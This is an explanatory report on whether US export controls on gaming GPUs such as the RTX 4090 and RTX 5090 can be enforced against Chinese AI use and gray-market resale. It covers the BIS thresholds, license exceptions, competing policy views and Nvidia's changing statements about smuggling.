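# Can US export restrictions on gaming GPUs such as the RTX 4090 be enforced against AI inference and gray-market resale?

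## What the United States restricts, and how a gaming card came to be included

The GeForce RTX 4090 is a gaming graphics card that the American chip company Nvidia released in October 2022. Since November 17, 2023, exporting one to China has required US government authorization. The restriction also covers the card's successor, the RTX 5090. It is part of a wider set of controls on advanced chips that the United States adopted to slow China's military use of artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the chips under these controls are expensive data center processors. Gaming cards are harder to police because shops all over the world stock them, one fits in a backpack, and people can rent access to one over the internet.

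A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip built to draw images, which requires doing the same simple arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once. AI models need the same kind of arithmetic, so a chip that is good at games is often good at AI too. A gaming card is a GPU sold to consumers on a circuit board with its own memory. Data center chips, such as Nvidia's H100, are AI processors designed or marketed for servers. The distinction is partly commercial, since Nvidia's L40 and L40S server cards use the same silicon as the RTX 4090, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 4090 Subject to China Export Restrictions Starting November 17* (2023).

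AI work has two stages. Training creates a model by adjusting billions of numbers to fit huge amounts of data, and for the largest models it takes thousands of linked chips running for weeks. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers, which a single card can do if the model fits in the card's memory.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls. Its regulations sort goods into numbered entries, and the entry for advanced chips is 3A090. To send such a chip to a restricted destination, a seller needs BIS's permission for that shipment, called an export license, unless the regulations provide an exception.

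This duty still applies after the first sale. A shop in Tokyo can sell an RTX 4090 to a local customer without US authorization, but if the customer then mails the card to Shenzhen, that is a "reexport" and needs the same authorization as a shipment from California. The regulations also cover "in-country transfers", in which a card changes hands inside a restricted country. They apply even though the chip was made in Taiwan, because what BIS calls the foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to foreign-made chips whose production relied on American equipment. According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the rule for advanced chips has covered shipments to 44 countries and Macau since late 2023.

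### From the 2022 rule to the 2023 rule

BIS issued the first version of the chip controls on October 7, 2022. They covered a chip only if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 (calculation below) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions. The second requirement made sense for a rule about training, because thousands of chips sharing one training run must constantly pass results to each other, and slow links leave them idle.

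Gaming cards have no such links. The RTX 4090 connects to the rest of the computer through an ordinary expansion slot, which transfers data at a small fraction of 600 gigabytes per second, so the 2022 rule did not cover it even though its processing score was high enough.

Nvidia then kept selling data center chips to China by designing two, the A800 and the H800, with links slow enough to stay outside the rule. BIS concluded that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 17, 2023) removed the link test. The change was evidently aimed mainly at the A800 and H800, but the link test was also the only thing that had kept the fastest gaming cards outside the rule.

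BIS also wanted to restrict slower data center chips, since a buyer can make up for slow chips by purchasing more of them. CSET believes officials hoped to lower the processing limit from 4,800 to 1,600, but saw that this alone would restrict obsolete server chips and many gaming cards that the government did not want to control. BIS therefore added criteria based on a chip's processing power relative to its area and whether its maker designs or markets it for data centers.

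The text of the rule suggests that BIS expected to restrict some consumer chips, so the RTX 4090 was probably not included by accident. BIS wrote a separate, lighter procedure headed "for Consumer-Grade ICs With AI Capabilities" (ICs are integrated circuits, or chips). Tom's Hardware took a different view, calling the card "a perhaps unintended casualty" of measures that made more sense for server parts. BIS apparently did not want to restrict ordinary consumer chips, and it kept the limit at 4,800 for chips outside data centers.

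### How the rules measure a chip

The processing score is called total processing performance, or TPP. The definition starts from the multiply-accumulate operation, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. This is the basic step of nearly all AI arithmetic. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

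The factor of 2 reflects the industry convention of counting one multiply-accumulate as two operations. Manufacturers' data sheets normally include that doubling already, so in practice one multiplies the advertised number of operations by the bit length, the number of binary digits in each input. This puts different number formats on one scale, because a chip can typically do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both score 4,800. If a chip's formats produce different scores, the highest one counts.

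Nvidia's specifications list about 660 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the RTX 4090. Multiplying 660 by 8 gives a TPP of about 5,280, which is 10% over the limit. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as large, but it relies on "sparsity", a shortcut that skips part of the calculation when enough of the numbers are zero. The rule counts only "dense" performance, without this shortcut.

Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. The area includes only logic built with modern three-dimensional transistors, which, as CSET explains, typically means manufacturing processes of 16 nanometers or finer. Separate memory stacks do not count. Density is a rough measure of how advanced a chip is, and it stops a manufacturer from escaping the rule by selling many small, efficient chips in place of one big one. Splitting a design over several chips on one circuit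 board does not avoid the rule either, because the chips' scores are added together.

Together the criteria produce four groups:

| Kind of chip | TPP and performance density | What an export to China needs |
|---|---|---|
| Data center, upper tier | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density of 5.92 or more | Ordinary license |
| Data center, lower tier | TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with density from 1.6 up to 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density from 3.2 up to 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |
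| Not for data centers, fast | TPP of 4,800 or more | Advance notice to BIS |
| Not for data centers, slower | TPP below 4,800 | Nothing under this entry |

A gaming card's classification therefore depends on a single number, and density is irrelevant. BIS justified the 2023 limits mainly by the danger of training AI models, but an RTX 4090 is classified the same way whether the buyer intends to train a model, run one or play games.

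### The confusion of late October 2023

For some days after the announcement, it was unclear whether the rule covered the RTX 4090. Nvidia first told investors in a filing that the rule affected the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40, L40S and RTX 4090, a list that HotHardware's *NVIDIA Discloses US Ban On GeForce RTX 4090 Graphics Cards Exports* reported. The following week, Nvidia disclosed in a second filing that the government had told it the new requirements applied immediately, without the 30-day delay. The list of products in that filing did not include the RTX 4090.

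In *Nvidia RTX 4090 looks to have escaped China ban*, Thubron took the omission as good news for the card, noting that the filing referred to products that were over the processing limit and also for data centers. That detail probably explains the omission better than an exemption does, because the second filing concerned the early start, which applied to data center products. The gaming card stayed on the original timetable. Tom's Hardware soon confirmed, citing people familiar with the matter, that the RTX 4090 restriction would begin on November 17, the date in the published rule.

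The restriction also disrupted production, because sending the chips to a factory in China to be mounted on boards counts as an export. Companies such as Asus and MSI therefore faced having to move their RTX 4090 assembly elsewhere.

### "Banned" or "license required"?

The US regulations on exporting the RTX 4090 to China are milder than the ban that news reports usually describe. BIS's *Part 740* defines a license exception as an authorization to export, under stated conditions, something that would otherwise need a license. One such exception is Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), which BIS created in the October 2023 rule.

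The eligibility paragraph in BIS's *Part 740* makes everything in entry 3A090 eligible for NAC except products that are both "designed or marketed for use in a datacenter" and in the upper tier, paragraph 3A090.a. The H100 meets both conditions, so it is excluded. The RTX 4090 has an upper-tier score, but Nvidia sells it for games, so it remains eligible. CSET reads the text the same way and uses the RTX 4090 as its example.

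Under the procedure BIS set out in 2023, an exporter must have a written purchase order and notify BIS before the first shipment under that order. BIS and other agencies then have 25 calendar days to weigh the national security risk. If they do not object, the exporter receives a confirmation number and can ship. The exception is unavailable if they object or if the export is for a military user or purpose, and it does not override other restrictions, such as the Entity List of companies to which BIS restricts exports.

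CSET calls this an "expedited license" and adds that the standard of review is unknown. The description seems fair, because the exporter still has to ask and the government can still refuse. BIS may also suspend any exception without notice. Nvidia designed a slower card for China, which suggests that it did not want to build a retail business on the procedure. Legally, exporting the RTX 4090 to China requires a license, with an exception on advance notice, though Chinese shoppers experienced roughly a ban.

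Part 740 has exceptions for low-value shipments and personal baggage, but neither is available for these chips going to China. Formally, a traveler who packs a single RTX 4090 for Shanghai faces the same restriction as a wholesaler.

Older guides mislead on Chinese companies' foreign offices. CSET wrote that an RTX 4090 for a Baidu subsidiary in Vietnam needed no license, which was correct under the original 2023 text. In April 2024 BIS split the exception in two. According to *Update to License Code C68 (NAC) (NO notification required)*, the version that requires notice now covers companies headquartered in China "wherever located", and the version that doesn't is for other buyers in the remaining restricted countries. Guidance from BIS (2026), dated May 31, repeats that sales to Chinese-headquartered companies need a license unless a listed exception applies, and NAC is one of those exceptions.

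The newest change, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19 and restricts exports to foreign data centers that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. It amends Part 740, among others, but its summary does not mention withdrawing NAC. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's memo *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new control covers everything in entry 3A090 except high-bandwidth memory, and that includes gaming cards over the limit.

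### Where individual products stand

Entry 3A090 does not name products, so the status of most cards has to be worked out from their specifications. HotHardware's *How NVIDIA Allegedly Plans To Dodge Blackwell AI Chip Export Restrictions* lists the RTX 4090 D, the slower version for China, with 456 tensor cores (the units that do AI arithmetic), compared with 512 in the original. At the same clock speed, this lowers the TPP from 5,280 to about 4,700, just under the limit.

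The RTX 5090 D, which also scores just under 4,800, is a less clear case because Nvidia followed it with a "v2" for the same market. Peddie writes in *Second best not good enough says China* that Nvidia cut the memory from 32 to 24 gigabytes to comply with US controls. The TPP formula does not include memory, which implies that Nvidia was also designing to a limit on memory.

The H20, a data center chip made for China that also scores below the 3A090 limits, came under a license requirement in April 2025. Three months later, the government reversed course and promised approvals, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. heise online's *USA grants first licenses for export of Nvidia GPUs to China* reported the first licenses soon afterwards.

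In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) names the H200 as one of the chips covered. The revision's conditions include capping shipments to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to US customers. The much slower L4 and L40S should qualify for the same review if their exporters meet the conditions.

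The TPP figures in the table are calculations from Nvidia's specifications, at dense rates.

| Product | Approximate TPP | US status for export to China, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 5,280 | License required; exception on advance notice |
| RTX 4090 D | 4,700 | Below the 3A090 limit |
| RTX 5090 | 6,700 | License required; exception on advance notice |
| RTX 5090 D | 4,750 | Below the 3A090 limit; a separate memory limit probably applies |
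| RTX 5090 D v2 | 4,750 | Below the 3A090 limit; Nvidia designed it to comply |
| RTX Pro 5500 | Not established | Depends on its TPP and on whether Nvidia markets it for data centers |
| L4 | 1,940 (density 6.6) | Ordinary license required |
| L40S | 5,860 | Ordinary license required |
| H20 | 2,370 | License required since April 2025; BIS has granted some |
| H200 | 15,800 | License required; case-by-case review since January 2026 |

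The L4 shows how much the data center criterion matters. Its processing score is little more than a third of the RTX 4090's, yet it needs an ordinary license and cannot use the notice procedure, because Nvidia sells it for servers and its density is above 5.92. The same criterion makes the RTX Pro 5500 hard to classify. It belongs to Nvidia's professional range, and if it counts as a data center product, its limit could fall from 4,800 to 1,600.

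A card that the United States allows to be exported may still be barred from China. In May 2026, Chinese customs told logistics firms and card makers that it would not clear the RTX 5090 D v2. The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA’s RTX 5090D V2 imports* describes the decision as part of a wider campaign in which Beijing has told its largest AI companies to stop buying Nvidia processors, including the H20.

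## The main views on whether the restrictions can be enforced

People who argue about whether the United States can enforce its restriction on the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 often mean different things by "enforce", but they would still disagree if they shared a definition. Some think the government could enforce the restriction if it tried harder. Others expect many cards to get through but think the restriction is worthwhile anyway. Some think no amount of effort would work, and some think gaming cards are the wrong thing to police.

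Nearly everyone who has taken a public position on enforcement was discussing data center chips such as the H100. It is often doubtful whether their arguments also apply to gaming cards sold in shops.

### Three meanings of "enforced"

In the strictest sense, a restriction is enforced only if no restricted cards reach China. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, applied this standard to advanced chips at a hearing on December 3, 2026, saying that if the chips are going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Even one RTX 4090 carried into China in a traveler's suitcase would count as a failure. Nobody has a plausible way to prevent that when shops sell the cards over the counter, so by this standard the restrictions on gaming cards can't be enforced.

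Under a looser standard, the restrictions are enforced if too few cards get through to make much difference to what Chinese companies and the Chinese military can do with AI. How many cards that is depends on what other chips the buyers can get. Ten thousand smuggled RTX 5090s would matter a lot if the buyers had no other AI chips, but very little if they could legally buy a million better ones.

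Law enforcement officials tend to use "enforced" to mean that the government finds and punishes violators. David Peters, who heads export enforcement at BIS, told a House subcommittee in February 2026 that companies should follow the law or expect consequences. Peters (2026) listed indictments, arrests and fines as signs of progress.

A government can meet one of these standards and fail another. Prosecutors may bring only a few cases and win them all while shipments of the cards continue. Imports can also fall without any American enforcement, as when Chinese customs stopped clearing the RTX 5090 D v2.

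### Enforceable with more effort

Peters gave the official version of this view. He testified that misuse of American technology has outgrown the bureau's resources and that violators exploit its limited staffing. More staff, better data analysis and higher penalties would therefore, in his view, deter more of them. His best evidence was that his office received $87 million in fiscal year 2025 and generated about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution, more than three times its funding. This suggests that there are probably more violations to find.

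However, the figures are weaker evidence about smuggling than they look, because the largest fines Peters named were against established American firms with assets the government can reach. Applied Materials was fined $252 million for exporting chipmaking equipment, and Cadence Design Systems was fined $95 million for exporting technology to restricted companies. Someone who buys graphics cards in Kuala Lumpur and mails them to Shenzhen is much harder to fine.

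Politicians in both parties agree that BIS needs more money. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, said the administration had requested a 77% increase in the bureau's budget and the Senate had agreed to only 23% (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks*, 2026). His Democratic counterpart, Sydney Kamlager-Dove, called export controls "only as effective as our ability to enforce them" (Office of Congresswoman Sydney Kamlager-Dove, *RM Kamlager-Dove Delivers Opening Remarks*, 2026). For fiscal 2027, the administration has asked for $450 million and enough posts to double the export control staff (Gerut, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, 2026).

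Huizenga also introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. He said that with the bill, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek could "never again" get the chips it needs on the black market. His claim is close to Scott's standard, and few specialists promise as much.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, makes the most detailed case that enforcement can be improved. According to the paper, smuggling persists partly because American chips are better than Chinese ones, which the government would not want to change, but the other causes can be fixed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had one export control officer to investigate violations, inspect sites and deal with companies across all of Southeast Asia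 and Australasia. Setting up a shell company takes hours or days and a few thousand dollars, while exposing one can take investigators years.

The law also gives sellers little reason to investigate their buyers. An exporter commits a crime only by breaking the rules willfully, so a company that does minimal checking and learns nothing about the final buyer is safer than one that investigates and finds a problem. Grunewald and Fist argue that, as a result, chip companies often do not know where their products end up.

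They propose six remedies:

- chip companies and distributors should check buyers much more thoroughly
- sellers should notify BIS when controlled chips change owner or location abroad
- chip designers should add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China
- intelligence agencies should help BIS map smuggling networks
- Congress should reward whistleblowers and let private citizens sue violators
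- Congress should raise BIS's budget

They are optimistic for two reasons. Serious efforts against AI chip smuggling are recent, so easy improvements remain. The market is also concentrated. They put Nvidia's share of AI chips at 80 to 95 percent, and its chips usually reach customers through a limited group of server makers. If Nvidia checked its buyers properly and made its partners do the same, the stricter checks would cover most smuggling cases.

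Other specialists want to intervene at different points in the supply chain. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, proposes certifying distributors and requiring them to use approved shippers. In the CyberScoop article *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg*, Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies points out that the regulations stop components from leaving the United States but do not stop Chinese firms from buying them there. He wants Congress to require closer scrutiny of customers before goods reach an airport.

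Burnham's point applies to gaming cards, but most of the remedies fit them badly. Nvidia can question a server maker who ordered 500 machines, but it has no such contact with someone who buys one card at a shop. Grunewald and Fist evidently had bulk orders in mind, because they would require notification only for transfers of more than 100 controlled items and suggest a floor of $1 million for whistleblower awards, which equals about 500 RTX 5090s at Nvidia's launch price of $1,999. Both limits are sensible ways to keep BIS from being overwhelmed by paperwork, but they leave out resellers who sell twenty cards at a time.

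Higher penalties would probably also do less here than Peters hopes. He testified that BIS can fine a violator at most twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher, and compared this unfavorably with the $1.2 million available under the arms export rules. But $374,000 is well over a hundred times the launch price of an RTX 5090. Small resellers are more likely emboldened by the slim chance that anyone will notice, which higher fines do not change.

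For gaming cards, the view therefore depends on whether methods built for a few large sales can be extended to many small ones. In introducing an earlier paper, CNAS (2024) itself described the existing controls as difficult to enforce and vulnerable to shell companies, even for data center chips, so it argued for building safeguards into the chips themselves.

### Imperfect but worthwhile

A restriction can also work even if many chips get past it. If the total computing power available to Chinese developers limits what they can build, every chip that fails to arrive slows them down. The chips that do arrive cost more, come late and in awkward quantities, and have no warranty. On this view, a government does not need to stop smuggling as long as it keeps smuggling more expensive and less reliable than ordinary trade.

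Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2026 that China's lack of advanced chips and its inability to make them at scale were the "central bottleneck" keeping it from overtaking the United States in AI (Pottinger, 2026). Two House committee chairmen, Rick Crawford and Brian Mast, reached a similar conclusion after a classified briefing in April. In a joint statement released by the House Intelligence Committee (2026), they credited the controls with strengthening the American lead and also accused China of smuggling, without treating the two claims as conflicting.

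Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, made a more modest case, testifying that the controls are no panacea but have bought time, according to the Coalition for a Prosperous America. The most persuasive testimony may come from the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, whom Grunewald and Fist quote as saying in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but bans on shipments of advanced chips.

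Denying service and support may work less well against gaming cards than against large groups of linked servers. Nvidia told Gerut in May 2026 that diverting its systems was "a recipe for failure" because it does not service them. That is plausible for linked servers, which need specialist maintenance, but a gaming card is designed to work in a home computer without help from Nvidia's engineers. When cards do break, Chinese repair shops can fix them. *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by the American hardware review outlet Gamers Nexus, describes independent shops that salvage parts from dead boards and rebuild restricted cards with more memory than Nvidia's official versions have.

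That leaves price and volume. The evidence on price from data center chips counts against this view. Grunewald and Fist found in press investigations that chips smuggled in 2024 cost little more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks. If the same is true of the RTX 5090, the restrictions are closer to an inconvenience than a barrier for Chinese buyers.

People who hold this view also rarely specify how much leakage would count as failure. Representative John Moolenaar (2025), who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, wrote to the commerce secretary that the controls had been "highly effective" and were forcing China into "increasingly desperate illicit procurement". He may be right, but if both heavy and light smuggling count as signs that the controls work, no amount of smuggling could show that they have failed.

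Crawford and Mast were praising the controls as a whole, which cover chipmaking machinery as well as AI chips. Their assessment could be right even if the rules on gaming cards contributed nothing.

### Unenforceable

Gamers Nexus provides the most vivid evidence for doubting that the restrictions can be enforced. Its team spent about three weeks in Hong Kong, Shenzhen, Taipei and other cities, interviewing middlemen, users and repairers. Its main observation, as much about law as about commerce, was that what the US government regards as a black market is, in China, "simply a 'market'". Several people answered the same question with the same Chinese idiom about opening one eye and closing the other, meaning that everyone involved pretends not to notice.

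The team also interviewed a Chinese national in the United States who was buying video cards, stripping them and shipping the GPUs to Chinese companies. One of its viewers met a smuggler who drove around several western states with GPU-testing equipment in his car.

One can build a general argument from observations like these. Gaming cards have thousands of sellers, and none of them can know what a customer will do next. The cards are small and valuable, so smuggling even a few is profitable. The final buyer is in China, where the purchase is lawful and where, according to Grunewald and Fist, Chinese law and a bilateral agreement reportedly limit BIS investigations. Blocking one route makes the cards scarcer in China, which raises their price there and increases the reward for opening another route. Greg Thomas, who runs a company that monitors gray markets in chips, told Gerut that export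 controls have created an artificial scarcity and that smugglers keep at it because "the money is just too good".

Long before the chip controls existed, Congress acknowledged in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that controls imposed by one country alone on widely available items are generally less effective, as Gerut notes. This applies only partly to gaming cards. Shops around the world stock them, but every RTX 5090 contains a chip that Nvidia designed, which gives the US government more influence over the supply than it has over an ordinary microcontroller with many foreign substitutes.

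Analysts who emphasize evasion often do not call enforcement hopeless. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *AI Chip Smuggling*, a briefing from the Bloomsbury Intelligence and Security Institute in London, finds that smugglers of data center chips have "systematically evaded" the controls and adapt as the rules tighten. Yet she expects the United States to respond with stricter controls and does not suggest giving up. Thomas puts much of the blame on a compliance culture in the chip industry that has not kept up, which companies could change.

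Their caution seems right, because the argument about prices is weaker than it appears. Scarcity raises the reward for smuggling, but a higher price also means that fewer people can afford the cards. Although some cards will always get through, enforcement may still reduce the number. Showing that enforcement is pointless would require evidence that it barely affects the volume reaching China.

Interviews with people in the trade cannot supply that evidence. Gamers Nexus found people whose business was working, but it could not interview the smugglers who gave up or never started because the risk was too high. Its investigation establishes that people in China who want restricted cards can get them, which is enough to rule out enforcement in Scott's sense. It does not establish how much AI computing the trade supplies.

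### The wrong target

Someone could accept that the restriction is partly enforceable and still think enforcing it is a waste of effort. Gaming cards lack the fast links needed to train the largest AI models, so they can meet only a small part of Chinese developers' needs. Peters describes his investigators as "spread thin", and time spent on graphics cards takes them away from server shipments worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

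The restrictions also burden people who have nothing to do with AI. In October 2026 the American electronics chain Micro Center began asking buyers of the RTX 5090 for identification and a promise not to export it. TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026) noted that the declaration followed federal guidance but did not appear to be a federal requirement. According to TechRadar's *Micro Center reportedly now makes you fill out a form*, some customers hated the idea and others favored it.

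Nvidia made part of this case in January 2025, when it objected that the outgoing Biden administration's new limits on AI chip exports to most of the world would cover technology already common in gaming PCs. But Laird, in *Nvidia denounces Biden administration's 'rigged' and 'misguided' new AI chip export restrictions*, thought the RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 were the only gaming cards the rules would affect. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rules.

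Nvidia has a financial interest in this view, though, because it earns money on every card it sells, wherever the card ends up. It also does not want the government to concentrate on data center chips, since it has sought permission to sell those to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that the Chinese military was unlikely to depend on American technology, which is an argument against chip controls in general. The point about gaming cards could still be right, but it would be more convincing with support from people who have less at stake.

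The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, only partly supports this view in *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* IAPS agrees that advanced models typically require thousands of data center chips, but it also finds that some gaming GPUs suit some demanding workloads, which makes them potential substitutes.

The argument's main weakness is that buyers can substitute one chip for another. Gaming cards may look unimportant today because Chinese buyers can still get better chips, legally or illegally. If BIS took the advice and cut off the supply of data center chips, more of those buyers would presumably turn to gaming cards, which would then matter more. Some appear to have done so already. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s “Banned” RTX 5090s Mysteriously Surface in China* reports that Chinese workshops are adding memory to gaming cards and fitting them with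 a different type of cooler for AI work. Nobody would make these changes for gamers, so they are evidence of demand for AI use, but they don't show that the total number of cards is large.

It is also unclear how much effort the government would save by ignoring gaming cards. In October 2026 prosecutors accused a California executive of smuggling more than $300 million worth of Nvidia servers to China. Connor (2026), in *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named in alleged $300 million NVIDIA*, reported that the case named the RTX 5090 and RTX 4090. If the same networks handle servers and gaming cards, one investigation can cover both. Ignoring gaming cards would then save effort only on the separate trade in small quantities, which BIS probably spends little time on now.

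### Nvidia's changing account of smuggling

People on several sides of this debate rely on Nvidia for information about where its products go, so it matters that the company's account has changed. In May 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". According to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), a Fortune commentary by Carlo Caro, he pointed out that one of the company's Grace Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tonnes and said that buyers monitored themselves carefully. Burnham recalls that on another occasion that year he called reports of diversion "tall tales". The point about weight never applied to gaming cards such as the RTX 4090, which weighs about two kilograms.

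BIS disagreed with him. When lawmakers asked Peters in February 2026 whether chips were being smuggled, he answered, "Simply put, yes", the Lokmat Times reported.

By May 2026, when Nvidia gave Gerut its "recipe for failure" statement, the company had shifted its emphasis from whether smuggling happened to whether it worked. It added that its own checks had led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers and called the existing enforcement mechanisms "rigorous and effective". *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (Morales, 2026) reports that two months later, under pressure from Washington, Nvidia had reportedly cut that list and sent out inspectors. US officials were apparently still unsatisfied in October, when *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reported that they had identified gaps in the company's vetting.

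On December 1, Nvidia announced three new compliance and security posts reporting to its chief executive, Jensen Huang (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*). Two days later, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. This was his first public acknowledgment of such smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

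Huang did not concede that Nvidia had broken any rules. He said Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them, and that it could not control everything that happened further down the supply chain. He also promoted an Nvidia product called Fleet Intelligence, which helps locate chips. When Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading the public, he replied, "It was not a lie" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said he had believed that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, was not diverting chips.

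The timing makes that defense awkward. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, a month after Huang said there was no evidence, because its inspectors had the impression that the customer did not want them to see some of the equipment. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the inspectors' suspicion is not proof, but Nvidia evidently found it serious enough to end the relationship. Huang did not publicly acknowledge smuggling for another year and a half.

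Each of Nvidia's positions also suited its business at the time. If there was no smuggling, or if smuggled systems were useless, the government had little reason to impose new duties on the company. Now that Huang has admitted the problem, voluntary measures may help head off compulsory ones. But Grunewald and Fist quote Nvidia as saying that illicit trade burdens its business. This is plausible because, as they point out, widespread smuggling could lead BIS to extend the restrictions to countries where the company sells legally. The December admission deserves more weight than the earlier denials, since it was against Nvidia's interest. However, Huang was talking about computers with Nvidia chips in them, so his statement is not evidence of how many gaming cards reach China.

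### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much inconvenience to shoppers a small gain in security can justify. Much of it, however, depends on facts:

- **Does the processing limit pick out the cards that matter for AI?** If a card just below 4,800 TPP is nearly as useful as one just above it, even perfect enforcement would deny Chinese buyers very little.
- **How good are gaming cards at inference, compared with the chips Chinese buyers can get legally?** The case for ignoring gaming cards requires a low answer. If a few cards can run a valuable model, small leaks matter more, and so does stopping them.
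- **How many restricted cards reach China, and what do buyers there pay?** A large price premium with modest volumes would support those who think a leaky restriction is worthwhile. Cheap and plentiful cards would count against them.
- **When shops, manufacturers or prosecutors close one route, does the total flow fall or only move?** This is the main point at issue between those who want more inspectors and those who think inspectors are futile.
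- **Can Chinese developers rent the same cards abroad?** If renting is cheap and hard to police, keeping the physical cards out of China achieves less, however well BIS does it.
- **Would tracking survive in a card that its owner can open and rebuild?** Much of the optimism about enforcement comes from location checks designed for servers in data centers. A gaming card in a private home, or on the bench of a repair shop in Shenzhen, is a harder case.

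## Can a threshold separate gaming cards from AI chips?

A limit on processing speed does little good if the cards just below it are nearly as useful for AI as the cards just above it. This is true of the limit of 4,800 total processing performance (TPP). The RTX 4090 D, which Nvidia designed for China, has 89% of the RTX 4090's TPP and the same memory. Some other threshold might do better. BIS has tried measures based on speed, speed per square millimeter, the use a chip is marketed for and, since 2025, memory bandwidth, which is how much data a chip can read from its memory per second.

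### One gaming card, step by step

The RTX 4090 D is a good test case for the October 2023 rule because every part of the rule is relevant to it. Its TPP is about 4,707, and its die (the silicon that does the processing) measures about 609 square millimeters.

1. Is the TPP 4,800 or more? If so, the chip is in the upper tier of entry 3A090. At 4,707, the RTX 4090 D is not.
2. Is the TPP 1,600 or more, with a performance density (TPP divided by die area) of 5.92 or more? Dividing 4,707 by 609 gives about 7.7, so on the numbers the card belongs in the upper tier after all.
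3. A less dense chip could still fall in the lower tier, but that tier's density range stops short of 5.92, so the RTX 4090 D is too dense for it.
4. Does the exemption apply? BIS leaves a chip out of the entry altogether if its TPP is below 4,800 and its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centers. Nvidia sells the RTX 4090 D for games, so it is exempt.

The card therefore passes only because Nvidia sells it as a gaming card. If Nvidia sold the same chip at the same speed for servers, exporting it to China would require an ordinary license. A server version on this die would avoid both tiers only if its TPP were below about 1,950 (609 times 3.2, the lower tier's density limit for chips with a TPP below 2,400), which would make it almost 60% slower.

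Nvidia's L4, a small server card for inference, gets no such exemption and stays in the upper tier because of its density. It uses the same chip design as the RTX 4070 Ti, a mid-range gaming card that is about a third faster by the TPP measure but needs no license under this entry.

The table gives the same calculation for other products, using Nvidia's specifications.

| Product | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Tier on the numbers alone | Tier after the exemption |
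|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 5,280 | 609 | 8.7 | Upper | Upper, with the notice procedure |
| RTX 4090 D | 4,707 | 609 | 7.7 | Upper | None |
| RTX 5090 | 6,700 | 750 | 8.9 | Upper | Upper, with the notice procedure |
| RTX 5090 D and D v2 | 4,750 | 750 | 6.3 | Upper | None |
| L4 | 1,940 | 294 | 6.6 | Upper | Upper |
| H20 | 2,370 | 814 | 2.9 | None | None |

The H20 falls below both of the lower tier's cutoffs, with a TPP just under 2,400 and a density just under 3.2. Density is supposed to indicate how advanced a chip is, yet the H20 uses the same large die as the H100, whose density is about 19. Nvidia lowered the density by reducing how much arithmetic the die can do. CSET explains that the whole logic die counts toward a chip's area, so switching off part of the chip lowers its TPP but not its area.

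### What "designed or marketed" means

The exemption depends on the maker's intentions, which BIS has to infer. According to CSET, BIS and compliance lawyers look at whether the designer built in features meant for data centers, such as a socket for high-speed links, and whether its press releases or data sheets promote the chip for that use. The buyer's use of a card doesn't affect its classification, so an RTX 4090 D is still a gaming card when a company installs it in a server room.

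BIS accepted this because chips get denser with each generation, and it did not want the density test to gradually cover ordinary gaming cards. By the calculation above, the test would already have covered the RTX 4070 Ti without the exemption. BIS also asked the public for more precise ways to exempt chips that raise no concern about training large AI systems.

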